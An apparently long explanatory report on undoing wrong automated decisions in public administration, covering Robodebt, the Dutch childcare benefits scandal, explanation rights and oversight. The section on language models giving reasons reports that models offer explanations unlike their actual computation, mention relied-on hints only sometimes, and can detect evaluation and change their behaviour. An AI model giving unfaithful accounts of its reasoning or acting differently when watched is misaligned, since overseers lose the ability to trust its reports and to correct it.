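Suppose 20% of an agency's fraud flags are wrong, and stopping a wrongly flagged person's payment does €5,000 of harm that back-payment does not repair. If the agency waits a month to check the file, it overpays €300 for each correct flag and never recovers the money. The expected cost per flag is €1,000 (20% × €5,000) if the agency acts at once and €240 (80% × €300) if it waits.

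If *p* is the share of flags that are wrong, waiting is better when

*p* × 5,000 > (1 − *p*) × 300,

which means when *p* is more than 300/5,300, or about 5.7%. An agency whose flags are right 94% of the time should therefore still check first. Real flags can be much worse than that. Michigan's auditor general reviewed about 22,000 cases that the agency had labelled as fraud and, as Zinner reports, found no fraud in about 93% of them.

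The figures are invented, and changing them can reverse the answer. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Cost of acting at once | Cost of waiting | Waiting is better if more than this share of flags is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | €1,000 | €240 | 5.7% |
| Each check costs €100 in staff time | €1,000 | €340 | 7.5% |
| The check catches only half of the wrong flags | €1,000 | €740 | 10.7% |
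| The check takes six months | €1,000 | €1,440 | 26.5% |
| The lasting harm is only €1,000 | €200 | €240 | 23.1% |

At €300 a month, waiting becomes the more expensive choice after about four months, so an agency with a year's backlog of checks can't simply postpone every stop. It would have to hire more people to check files or flag fewer claimants.

The calculation also treats a euro of public money as equal to a euro lost by a family without savings. Giving the family's loss more weight lowers the threshold. A finance minister could reply that overpayments add up and come out of a budget for people in need. That is a reason to make the check quick, but the expected loss from waiting a month is still less than a quarter of the loss from acting at once.

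### Delayed, suspended and provisional decisions

An agency can delay the effect of an adverse decision. For example, it could write to a claimant on 1 March that the payment will stop on 1 April unless the claimant shows that the wages belong to somebody else. The delay is easy to program but helps only people who see the notice. MiDAS sent its questionnaires to online accounts that former claimants might not have opened for years, and failing to reply within ten days could lead to a finding of intentional fraud.

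Suspensive effect puts a decision on hold for longer, until any challenge is over. In Germany, an objection normally suspends an administrative decision, but there are exceptions, including decisions to withdraw basic income support from jobseekers. In the Netherlands, an objection suspends a decision only if a statute provides for it. Courts in both countries can order a suspension, but the claimant has to bring a second case to get one, while short of money.

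Human rights law is stricter where the harm would be irreversible. In *Gebremedhin v. France* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights held that an asylum seeker with a serious claim to be at risk of torture must have a remedy that automatically suspends removal.

Automatic suspension gives people a reason to challenge correct decisions, because payments continue even while a hopeless objection is pending. An agency can reduce this problem by deciding challenges quickly. It could also continue only the part of a benefit that covers rent, which would prevent the eviction at a lower cost, but the claimant would still need money for food.

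Suspending a refusal does not help a first-time applicant, who had no payment to begin with. That person needs a provisional decision, such as a three-month grant that an official must then confirm or end. But people may spend provisional money and then have to repay it. The Dutch state pays parents childcare benefit in advance, based on estimates, and settles the amount later, which is how families came to owe back a whole year's benefit. A provisional grant therefore needs a rule about money already spent, for instance that the agency will not reclaim it from anyone who answered honestly.

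An AI agent has to pause for approval before a step that is hard to reverse. Shi and DiFranzo point out that approval comes too late once a payment or message has gone out. They do not recommend asking for approval at every step, which can lead people to click without reading. An agent could read files and prepare a draft without interruption, then wait for approval before telling a landlord that a tenant's benefit has ended.

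### Finding everyone a fault has touched

Correcting one tenant's record leaves the faulty matching rule in place for everyone else. To correct the other wrong decisions, the agency needs to have logged, for each decision, the data used, the software version, the cut-off score, the official's action and any outside bodies that received the result. Staff could then find everyone whom version 3.2 matched by surname and birth date alone, recalculate their claims and tell the debt collectors to stop.

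Without such a log, the agency has to advertise for victims and wait for them to come forward. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, which is short for this purpose, given that Robodebt ran for more than four years. Keeping detailed logs for ten years creates a privacy risk, but an agency can store them separately and open them only to conduct audits and correct wrong decisions.

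A staged rollout limits how many wrongly treated people an agency has to find. If a new system wrongly stops 2% of payments, launching it for 400,000 claimants harms 8,000 people, while starting with 20,000 harms 400. But a small first stage can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one person in 10,000, there is about a 14% chance that it affects none of the first 20,000, and an agency could easily overlook it even if it affects two or three. The first group should therefore include people with unusual circumstances, such as foreign pensions or joint accounts.

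### Being able to switch the system off

Suppose an office decides 2,000 claims a day with software, and a person needs fifteen minutes for each. Doing the work by hand would take 500 hours a day, or about 71 people working seven hours each. If the office has kept only ten trained caseworkers, they can decide 280 claims a day, so with the software switched off the backlog would grow by 1,720 claims a day. Managers who know this will be tempted to leave a faulty system running.

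Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, uses the term "retained option value" for the alternatives that remain technically, contractually and organisationally feasible after an institution commits to a technology. Leaving a cloud supplier, for instance, can mean rewriting applications, moving large datasets, replacing login and monitoring services, and retraining staff. A government may therefore have the legal right to leave but be unable to do so without interrupting a service. Tran also finds that published national indicators largely do not measure whether leaving is feasible, so there is little evidence on how many public bodies could change course.

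Contracts can preserve part of this option. The agency can require the supplier to return its data in a usable format, hand over the documentation and keep the service running during a changeover at a fixed price. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a right to switch providers and bans switching charges from January 2027. The agency also needs staff who know what to do with the data once it is returned. It could have staff decide a small share of claims without the software every week, which would maintain their skills and provide a comparison for measuring the system's errors.

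With an expiry date, the agency's permission to use the system ends automatically after, say, two years unless someone renews it based on the evidence. This does little good if the office can no longer work without the system by then, because renewal becomes a formality. An expiry date is therefore more useful when combined with staff trained to do the work without the system.

A wrong decision is easier to undo when an alternative is ready, as it was for England's exam grades in 2020. After exams were cancelled during the pandemic, the regulator Ofqual used a statistical model that set nearly 40% of A-level grades below the schools' own assessments. Four days after the results came out, the government let students keep whichever grade was higher. It could act that fast because every school's assessments were already on file. These assessments were also flawed. Ofqual later found that schools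 had been generous, and more so in some subjects than in others.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of people using a fixed rule, not AI. The rule averaged the annual income in their tax records over 26 fortnights. A person might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly report no income while on benefits. Averaging gives A$500 in every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The scheme raised a debt against anyone who could not provide enough information to explain the difference.

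From July 2015 to November 2019, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures come from the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), in which the judge called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration". The government continued the scheme despite many tribunal decisions rejecting averaging and legal advice that the practice was unlawful. Claimants who won at the tribunal had their own debts annulled, but the department kept using the same rule against others.

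In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund the money. It could use its own records to identify who had paid. The refunds did not compensate people for the harm the debts had done in the meantime, and a class action settled in 2021 for another A$112 million. A royal commission then uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two claimants sought to reopen the settlement in September 2024, and the court approved a new one on 23 June 2026.

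The new settlement totals A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants. Compensation therefore averages A$3,800 each, before the A$35 million commission for the company that funded the litigation. Claimants who had money taken for unlawful debts can generally choose a fixed A$1,750 without evidence, and those who lost more can ask for an individual assessment. Compensation for psychiatric illness is capped at A$50,000.

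The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, where a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. The judge said that no sum could be adequate for the suffering. In these cases the state has annulled the debt and returned the money, but it cannot restore anything else.

Compensation could have reduced claimants' current benefits. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* explains that such payments can normally be subject to tax and government recovery, so Parliament had to legislate. An act exempting the Robodebt payments from benefit income tests and recovery rules received royal assent on 18 September 2026, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), and a tax exemption is to follow. Recipients must still report changes in their bank balances and assets.

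The repair is not finished. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated on 21 October 2026, lists October 2026 to March 2027 for the fixed payments and mid-2028 for the first individual payments. Some people will wait until nearly nine years after the scheme ended. The government had expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the new debt measure, but SBS News puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

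### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud or reclaimed ruinous sums from them over minor mistakes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Part of the harm came from a rigid reading of the law. If parents could not prove they had paid a small personal contribution, the authority might reclaim the entire year's benefit, so a missing €300 could create a debt of €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019.

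AI played a more limited part. The authority used a risk model trained on past cases to score benefit applications, and officials examined those with the highest scores. For some years, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the data protection authority later found unlawful and discriminatory. The model selected people for scrutiny, but officials imposed the large debts for missing documents under an all-or-nothing legal rule. A separate fraud team also treated whole groups of parents as suspects because they used the same childcare agency. Nobody can say how many parents would have avoided these harms without the model, but a better model would not have removed the all-or-nothing rule.

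The Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026) records that 69,577 people had applied for compensation by the end of 2025 and that the authority had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and about €40,400 on average. According to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, the state had paid more than €1.7 billion under this part of the scheme. The whole repair has a budget of about €11.3 billion for 2020 to 2028, or about €258,000 per recognised parent, though the budget also covers children, former partners, debts and administration.

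Families need more than money to rebuild their lives. The government pays private debts, municipalities help with housing, work and health, and children receive up to €10,000 each. By the end of 2025, 185 families who had moved abroad had returned with the state's help. Housing is often the obstacle to returning. Some housing associations may restore a family's old place in the queue, but the family still has to wait for a suitable home to become vacant.

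The repair process has its own errors and backlogs. About 14,740 parents were not recognised as victims in a first quick check but were after a fuller assessment. The repair office had received 19,903 objections and finished handling 11,200 of them. Most parents had to apply, but under a smaller scheme for housing, healthcare and child benefits, the office contacts people itself because it already knows who they are.

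Parents can also claim for further losses, such as a house or business. More than 20,000 had done so by 1 June 2026, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the responsible minister dated 3 July. The government wants to finish by the end of 2027. Under the old commission, the remaining claims would have taken at least another ten to twenty years.

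Compensation has also varied with the route a parent chose. Figures from Parliament on 1848 show that payments for further losses averaged €72,937 through a foundation and €26,000 through the commission. The government attributes the gap partly to differences between the groups of parents using each route.

A newer route, MijnHerstel, opened to all parents at once in December 2025, although a committee of affected parents had advised starting with a small group. The ministry wanted to give everyone an alternative immediately. Six months later, MijnHerstel had dealt with just over 500 parents, of whom about 75 had signed a settlement. A staged launch might have revealed problems sooner, but it would have kept some parents waiting longer for the option.

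Poor records have made it hard to settle who was a victim. In June 2026, the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. The dispute is partly about parents whose benefit the authority had stopped for not answering its letters, although it could not later show that it had sent any. The ministry has a database of letters sent and received, which an audit found reliable. The minister still called NRC's report incorrect and incomplete, because the database shows that a standard letter went out but not whether or how a parent responded. Settling the matter would mean assessing every parent again, which the minister refuses to do, and parents already recognised as victims keep their compensation.

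### People who relied on the first decision

That refusal protects parents who have already spent the compensation or used it to rebuild their lives. The same problem arises whenever an agency reverses a decision that benefited someone. Suppose software grants a housing benefit by mistake, and the recipient relies on it to sign a two-year lease. Withdrawing the benefit corrects the error but leaves the recipient with rent they would not have agreed to without it.

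German administrative law places extra limits on withdrawing favourable decisions. An authority generally may not withdraw an unlawful grant of money if the recipient relied on it and that reliance deserves protection, as it usually does once the money is spent. Recipients are not protected if they deceived the authority, gave it materially wrong information, or knew or should obviously have known of the error. An agency can apply the same idea by correcting a mistaken grant only for the future and giving the person enough notice to move or find other income.

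Protecting people who relied on a wrong decision is expensive when a system makes the same mistake many times. If software overpays 50,000 people by €600 each, writing off the debt costs €30 million, which comes from other taxpayers or claimants who didn't make the error either. But the agency chose the software and could have tested it, while an honest recipient usually had no way to notice the mistake.

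Reversing a wrong decision sometimes means taking something from a person who did nothing wrong, such as the family now living in a wrongly evicted tenant's flat or the applicant hired after software rejected a better one. In these cases, the wronged person can reasonably expect the next suitable flat or vacancy, and money for the time in between. It is therefore better to briefly delay allocating scarce goods than to reverse the allocation later.

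### Reversal as an excuse for carelessness

A manager who believes that any mistake can be undone has less reason to prevent mistakes. In the worked example, when the agency wrongly stops a €300 payment and later repays it, it pays only what it already owed, while the claimant suffers €5,000 of lasting harm. The agency may be strongly tempted to act at once, because its own accounts show no cost for doing so and a cost of €240 per flag for waiting.

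Making the agency compensate people in full would correct this only if most of them claimed. If three in ten claim, the expected bill for acting at once is 20% × 30% × €5,000 = €300, barely more than the cost of waiting, and a manager might reasonably expect a successor to pay it. In the Robodebt settlement, the number of people who registered was about 29% of the number against whom the government had raised unlawful debts.

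Decisions should still be reversible, since some errors will get through however careful the testing. But an agency should have to show that it can reverse a decision before it cites reversibility as a reason to launch the software. It could plant a fault that affects fifty invented claimants, then time how long staff take to find all fifty, correct their records and prepare the payments. If staff find only thirty, the agency should expect to miss real claimants too. It could also run the office for a day with the software switched off.

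## What must people be told?

Before an office can undo a wrong decision, someone has to notice the error, and often only the person affected can. A tenant will recognise that the wages on her file are someone else's if somebody shows her the figure. A court needs much more, including records and test results, and the public needs to know which systems exist and how often they fail. One document rarely serves all of them, because ten pages on the model's design would not help the tenant, and a regulator could not tell from a clear letter to her whether the same fault has affected 5,000 other people.

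### A bad and a good refusal notice

The person affected needs to know that software took part and what it did, which facts and which rule led to the result, and how to object and by when. Take the claimant whose joint account holds €18,000, most of which belongs to her mother. A bad notice might read:

> We have assessed your application using advanced data tools and our published criteria. Unfortunately, you do not qualify at this time. We are committed to fair and consistent decisions. Please visit our website for more information.

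A better one would be:

> We have refused your claim of 3 March because we counted €18,000 in savings, and the limit is €16,000. The €18,000 is the full balance of your joint account ending 4471 on 5 March. Our software read the balance and proposed a refusal, and a caseworker agreed. If part of this money belongs to someone else, please tell us and send any proof you have. You meet the savings rule if your own share is €16,000 or less. You can object free of charge until 14 April, online, by phone or at any of our offices. You can also ask for a copy of your file.

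The second notice is longer, but the claimant can find the mistake in a minute. If the office had written only "savings too high", she might have assumed it knew about her mother's share. The office also describes the caseworker's role accurately.

People find errors when they see their data. In a 2012 study for the US Federal Trade Commission, about 1,000 consumers reviewed their credit reports with help. One in five found an error that a credit bureau then corrected.

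### The right to an explanation of an automated decision

The leading European ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency gave her a score that suggested very good credit and explained that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this information was not enough. The Vienna authority responsible for enforcing that decision then refused to act, although the agency had told her nothing more, so she went back to court.

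The EU judges held in February 2025 that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, however complex the calculation. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that the Austrian court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result. The agency must also explain why the score it showed her differed from the assessment that led to the refusal.

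This GDPR right covers decisions that are solely automated, including a credit score that a lender relies on heavily. It may not help a claimant whose caseworker treated a score as one factor among several.

### New duties in the EU and Australia

The AI Act covers that claimant too. Article 26(11), which the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces, requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system listed in Annex III, even if the system only assists in the decision. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system. A deployer could meet the duty to inform with one sentence on a form, without explaining anything.

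The text in the European Commission's *Article 86* lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must rest on the system's output, have a legal or similarly significant effect, and in the person's view harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so solely automated decisions will mostly remain under the GDPR. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. A general description of the model would not achieve that because, as Crick points out, it may give people little idea of what happened in their own case.

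Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that Article 26 is among the duties postponed to December 2027. Article 86 is not postponed, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are postponed, so a deployer could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027 and that nobody can use Article 86 before then. A court may have to settle the point.

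Australia's new duty starts on 10 December 2026 and covers government agencies and most organisations with a turnover above A$3 million. According to the OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), from the national privacy regulator, they must add three things to their privacy policies:

- the kinds of personal information their programs use
- the kinds of significant decision that programs make alone
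- the kinds of significant decision in which a program does something "substantially and directly related" to the outcome, such as recommending a refusal

The duty covers simple rules as well as AI, and favourable decisions as well as refusals. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision-making transparency under the Privacy Act* adds that the duty applies to decisions made after the start date even if the organisation collected the data earlier.

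But the organisation does not have to notify anyone individually, answer questions about a decision or reconsider it. Someone refused a loan would have to find the lender's privacy policy and work out that a general sentence in it covered their case. Western Australia is stricter with its own public bodies. Since 1 July 2026 they have had to notify people of significant automated decisions, explain on request how they use automation, and let people ask for human intervention.

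### "You would have been approved if"

The EU judges' suggestion about different data describes what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it in 2017 as a way to explain a decision without revealing the model. If *x* is the applicant's data and *f* is the model, a program searches for the altered data *x′* that is closest to *x* and gives a different result:

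minimise *d*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) = approve,

where *d* measures how far apart the two sets of data are.

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants as follows, with income and debts in thousands of euros, and approves anyone who reaches 64:

score = 2 × income + 4 × years in current job + age − 3 × debts.

An applicant aged 24 earns €30,000, has been in her job for one year and owes €12,000. Her score is 60 + 4 + 24 − 36 = 52, so the bank refuses her. Each of these changes would bring her to exactly 64:

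| "You would have been approved if ..." | Can she act on it? |
|---|---|
| you owed €8,000 | Yes, if she can find €4,000 |
| you earned €36,000 | Only with a pay rise from her present employer |
| you earned €33,000 and owed €10,000 | Perhaps |
| you had been in your job for four years | Only by waiting |
| you were 36 | No |

All five statements are true, and there are endless other combinations of income and debt. Which change is smallest depends on how the bank measures distance. In euros, reducing the debt by €4,000 is a smaller change than earning €6,000 more. But if applicants' incomes typically differ by €12,000 and their debts by €5,000, the income change is 0.5 of the typical difference in income and the debt change is 0.8 of the typical difference in debt, so the income change is smaller.

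Advice based on one input can also be wrong in practice, because inputs affect each other. If the applicant moves to a new job that pays €36,000, her years in the job fall to zero and she scores 60, so the bank refuses her again. If she waits instead, she gains five points a year because her age increases along with her years in the job, and she qualifies after about two and a half years instead of three.

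A bank should therefore suggest two or three changes that the applicant could realistically make, and honour those suggestions for a fixed period, such as six months, even if it updates the model. It should also disclose important factors that she cannot change. A bank that mentions only the debt hides the fact that a 36-year-old with the same finances would have got the loan. She may want to ask a regulator whether the bank is allowed to use age in this way.

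### When a language model gives the reasons

A bank that uses a scoring formula can calculate from it what would have changed an applicant's result. A language model can write a fluent refusal letter, but the reasons in it may not be the ones that produced the result. The model generates an explanation as it generates any other text, and has no dependable access to the computation behind its earlier answer.

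In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One pathway in the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. In another Anthropic experiment that year, researchers put hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

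Those models are now old, but newer ones are harder to test. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. A model that accurately explains its reasons during a test therefore may not do so in daily use.

This is a legal problem as well as a technical one, because the EU judges asked for the principles "actually applied", and a plausible story composed afterwards would not qualify. An office can test a stated reason by changing the fact behind it. If a model refuses a claim and gives a late form as the reason, staff could run the file 100 times with the late date and 100 times with a date inside the deadline. If the model refuses 80 times in the first set and 78 in the second, lateness made little difference. If changing only the surname reduces refusals from 80 to 60, the office has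 found an influence that was missing from the stated reason.

Officials also give reasons that are not their real ones, but software is easier to test than an official because it can be run 200 times. This helps only if the office keeps the exact model version and runs the tests. For conditions such as a deadline or savings limit, it is safer for fixed-rule software to apply the rule and for the language model only to put the result into plain words.

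### What reviewers and courts need

A reviewer or judge must be able to check whether an explanation is true. To do so, they need the data as the system read it, the source of each item, the software version, the cut-off, the output and a record of what the official did. They also need the system's test results, including error rates for different groups. With these, an independent expert can rerun the case and see whether any fault is likely to affect other people.

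In the Dun & Bradstreet case, an expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the woman to be given her data, the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that the answer could be checked. Most applicants could do little with such a list, but another expert could use it to find out whether the agency had applied the formula it described.

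Without such material, an authority may be unable to defend its system. The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to combine personal data from many public bodies and identify people at higher risk of committing benefit or tax fraud. It kept the risk model and its indicators secret and did not tell people individually that it had processed their data. Civil society groups sued, and on 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

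The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but it had to decide whether the benefits justified the intrusion, and secrecy made it hard to show that they did. According to de Rechtspraak's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, the Dutch judiciary's own summary, the court found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The state said the system was fairly simple, but the judges could not check this. ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands* explains that nobody could be penalised on a risk report alone, but a report could lead to an investigation. The court was also concerned about possible discrimination, since the government had used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods. The government did not appeal.

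Teachers in Houston won a similar argument in 2017. Their school district used a private company's algorithm to score them and aimed to dismiss those it rated ineffective. According to Chatham House, a British research institute, a federal court let the teachers' claim proceed because they had no meaningful way to check or reproduce their scores. The district settled and dropped the system.

Wisconsin's Supreme Court was more tolerant in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending, although the court could not verify the tool's method. It barred judges from letting the score determine the sentence and required written warnings about the tool's limits, but a warning does not show a judge how wrong a particular score might be. Without seeing the formula, researchers later used COMPAS scores and records of who had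 reoffended to find that the tool predicted reoffending about as well as untrained volunteers did. For many disputes, such data are more useful than source code.

### How complete are public registers?

People outside a case usually have no file to inspect, so they depend on what organisations publish. A useful register entry names the system, its provider, the decisions it affects and the data it uses, and reports how it performs. An agency that says only "We use AI to support our caseworkers" tells the public almost nothing. It could instead report, for example, that its tool screened 40,000 claims last year and flagged 2,000, and that investigators found wrongdoing in 300 of those.

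The UK published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for such entries, in November 2021 and later made it mandatory for central government. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, according to a minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Murray, 2026, *Government Departments*). The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in the register in May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old, so the government had published only six in the first two and a half years.

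Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, a later count, found 136 records from 73 public bodies. That is clear progress, though the count does not show how many tools are missing. Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* attributes the slow start to departments having to search through large amounts of information to find out which tools they use. A department that finds this hard also has a management problem, because it cannot monitor tools it does not know it has.

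The Netherlands opened its algorithm register in December 2022, and by late 2024 it held several hundred entries, including many from municipalities. But of the 433 AI systems that 70 central government organisations reported to the Netherlands Court of Audit in 2024, only about 5% were in the register. A register can therefore have hundreds of entries and still omit most of the AI systems that central government uses.

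Australia's privacy regulator found a similar gap in October 2025. It checked the websites of 23 agencies with statutory permission to automate decisions. Four disclosed that they did so, and two more appeared to do so without disclosing it. The other 17 showed no sign either way, so the public could not tell whether they had ever used their permission.

The EU's planned database will cover more organisations but has deliberate gaps. The European Commission's *Article 49* requires providers of most Annex III systems to register them, and public bodies to register their use of them. Providers that consider their Annex III system not to be high-risk must register it too. The Commission proposed dropping that requirement, but Freshfields, a law firm, reports that a lighter version was kept. Private deployers don't have to register, so someone refused by a bank may find the scoring product in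 the database but not learn that the bank uses it. Entries on policing, migration and border control, where people have few other ways to discover a system, go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see.

### Gaming, trade secrets and too much information

The Dutch state argued that if it published SyRI's indicators, fraudsters would adapt to them. This can be a real drawback. In the earlier example, the model flags 900 of the 1,000 claimants who misstated their income. If publishing its indicators let a third of those 900 avoid being flagged, random checks on 5% of all claims would catch only about 15 of those 300.

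The argument for secrecy is much weaker for rules about who qualifies. The savings limit is already public law, and someone who repays a debt to qualify for a loan has usually become a better borrower, unless they secretly borrowed the money elsewhere. Even for fraud detection, an agency can publish the types of data it uses and its error rates, show a court the indicators in confidence, and tell people after an investigation why it selected them. The court in the SyRI case did not require the state to publish everything, but the state had disclosed too little for anyone to verify how the system worked.

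Companies also object that disclosure would give their methods to competitors. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU judges ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides case by case how much the person may see. They also held that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. Under this procedure, the person may still have to argue against evidence they have not seen.

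This conflict should arise less often than companies suggest, because a good refusal notice needs the claimant's data and the rule or main factors, not the full formula. Public buyers can avoid much of the remaining conflict through contracts that require providers to allow testing and disclosure to courts. They have good reason to do so, because the Court of Appeal held in *Bridges* (2020), a British case on police facial recognition, that commercial confidentiality did not excuse the police from their duty to check the software for racial and gender bias. Italian courts have gone further and let people who challenge a public decision demand the algorithm and its source code. By contrast, Australia's new duty excludes commercially confidential information, and an organisation can rely on that exclusion without anyone having to review its claim first.

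Too much information can be as useless as too little. If a person deals with 50 organisations and each privacy policy takes fifteen minutes to read, finding out which of them automate decisions takes more than twelve hours. The Australian regulator warns that excessive detail can defeat the purpose. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and official guidance says that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

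An office can put the reasons and the deadline on the first page and supply the rest on request. It can also test a notice before sending it. It could, for example, give 100 volunteers an invented case file and a refusal notice based on a wrong figure, then count how many find the mistake and know how to object. If 75 do both with a one-page notice and 40 with a six-page one, the office should send the one-page notice.

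## Who may approve, change or stop a system?

A good refusal notice lets a claimant dispute one decision, but not the cut-off score that put her under investigation or the agency's choice to score claimants at all. In many offices a data scientist or a supplier makes those choices, often without thinking of them as policy.

### Thresholds and targets as policy

Suppose an agency has 100,000 claimants, of whom 1,000 are committing fraud. A model scores each claim from 0 to 100, and the agency investigates everyone above a cut-off.

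| Cut-off | Frauds found | Frauds missed | Innocent people investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 500 | 500 | 495 |
| 50 | 750 | 250 | 1,980 |
| 30 | 900 | 100 | 4,950 |

If each fraud found saves €3,000 and each investigation costs €300, lowering the cut-off from 70 to 50 saves €750,000 and costs €520,500, a gain of €229,500. Lowering it further to 30 loses money, so an accountant would choose 50.

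But with a cut-off of 50, the agency investigates 1,485 more innocent people than with a cut-off of 70. If lost time, worry and late payments harm each of them by more than about €155, then 70 is the better cut-off. No dataset records the value of that harm. A developer who leaves the cut-off at 50 is assuming, probably without knowing it, that the harm is no more than about €155 per person.

Developers make a similar choice when they set the target variable, the outcome a model learns to predict. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict treatment costs as a proxy for illness. Because hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the software underestimated how ill Black patients were. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of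 patients receiving extra help from 18% to 47%.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues in *Beyond Individual Accountability* that governments can use such choices to settle political questions quietly. For example, a model that scores families for risk may treat a whole type of family as dangerous, though no legislature has debated the matter.

### Where the public can step in

| Point of control | Who can act | What they can decide | A common weakness |
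|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Parliament | Whether to allow a use at all | Too general to settle a cut-off |
| Procurement | Purchasing office, local council | Rights to test, change and leave the product | The supplier's defaults become policy |
| Impact assessment | The agency, outside experts | Which risks need safeguards | Staff write it after choosing the system |
| Consultation | People affected | What the designers have missed | The agency may ignore the answers |
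| Approval before use | Minister, regulator or elected council | Yes, no, or yes with conditions | Approval rests on forecasts |
| Periodic renewal | The body that approved it | Whether results justify continuing | The office can no longer work without it |
| Power to stop | A named official, a regulator or a court | Immediate suspension | Nobody is sure who holds it |

Procurement is easy to overlook because it looks like administration. *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, a FedScoop opinion piece about American agencies, argues that governance begins with procurement and that someone must have the power to suspend a system. If the contract does not let the agency change the system's cut-off, a later vote to change it may have no effect.

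*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a test for the power to stop a system. The paper is mainly about the companies that build the most advanced AI, but the test also suits a benefits office. The organisation should be able to name the person who holds the power, the date it took effect, a number that outsiders can check, and an occasion when someone used or tested the stop. The most telling number, according to the paper, is how many decisions changed after a challenge, because a good challenge often makes a stop unnecessary.

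People disagree about how far public control should reach. Bogiatzis-Gibbons describes a weaker form that covers only the state's own systems, which must be public, follow properly enacted laws and answer to an authority independent of the executive. The stronger form also covers companies and lets bodies such as citizens' assemblies ask whether AI should be used at all in a field like child protection.

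### Green's two-stage proposal

Green found that reviewers seldom catch a system's mistakes reliably, and proposed relying mainly on the institution instead of individual reviewers as the safeguard. In the first stage, the agency must justify the system in writing. The agency first checks whether the use crosses a "red line", such as police facial recognition, which Green would ban no matter how accurate it became.

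If it does not, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A well-tested algorithm may do most of the work on a decision that needs little discretion. People should decide alone when the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is poor. In the remaining cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may bring in the algorithm only if research shows that it helps them.

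Any plan for human oversight also needs evidence. Green suggests testing people and the algorithm together. The first tests would use members of the public in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and later ones would use the staff who will work with the algorithm. The agency must also plan how to monitor both staff and algorithm after launch. None of the policies in Green's survey required such tests before deployment.

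In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and may not use the system until the public or an elected body has approved it. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It requires city departments to report on a proposed surveillance technology, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's approval. Federal agencies could adapt their existing procedure for regulations, in which they publish a draft, take comments and explain how the final version responds to them.

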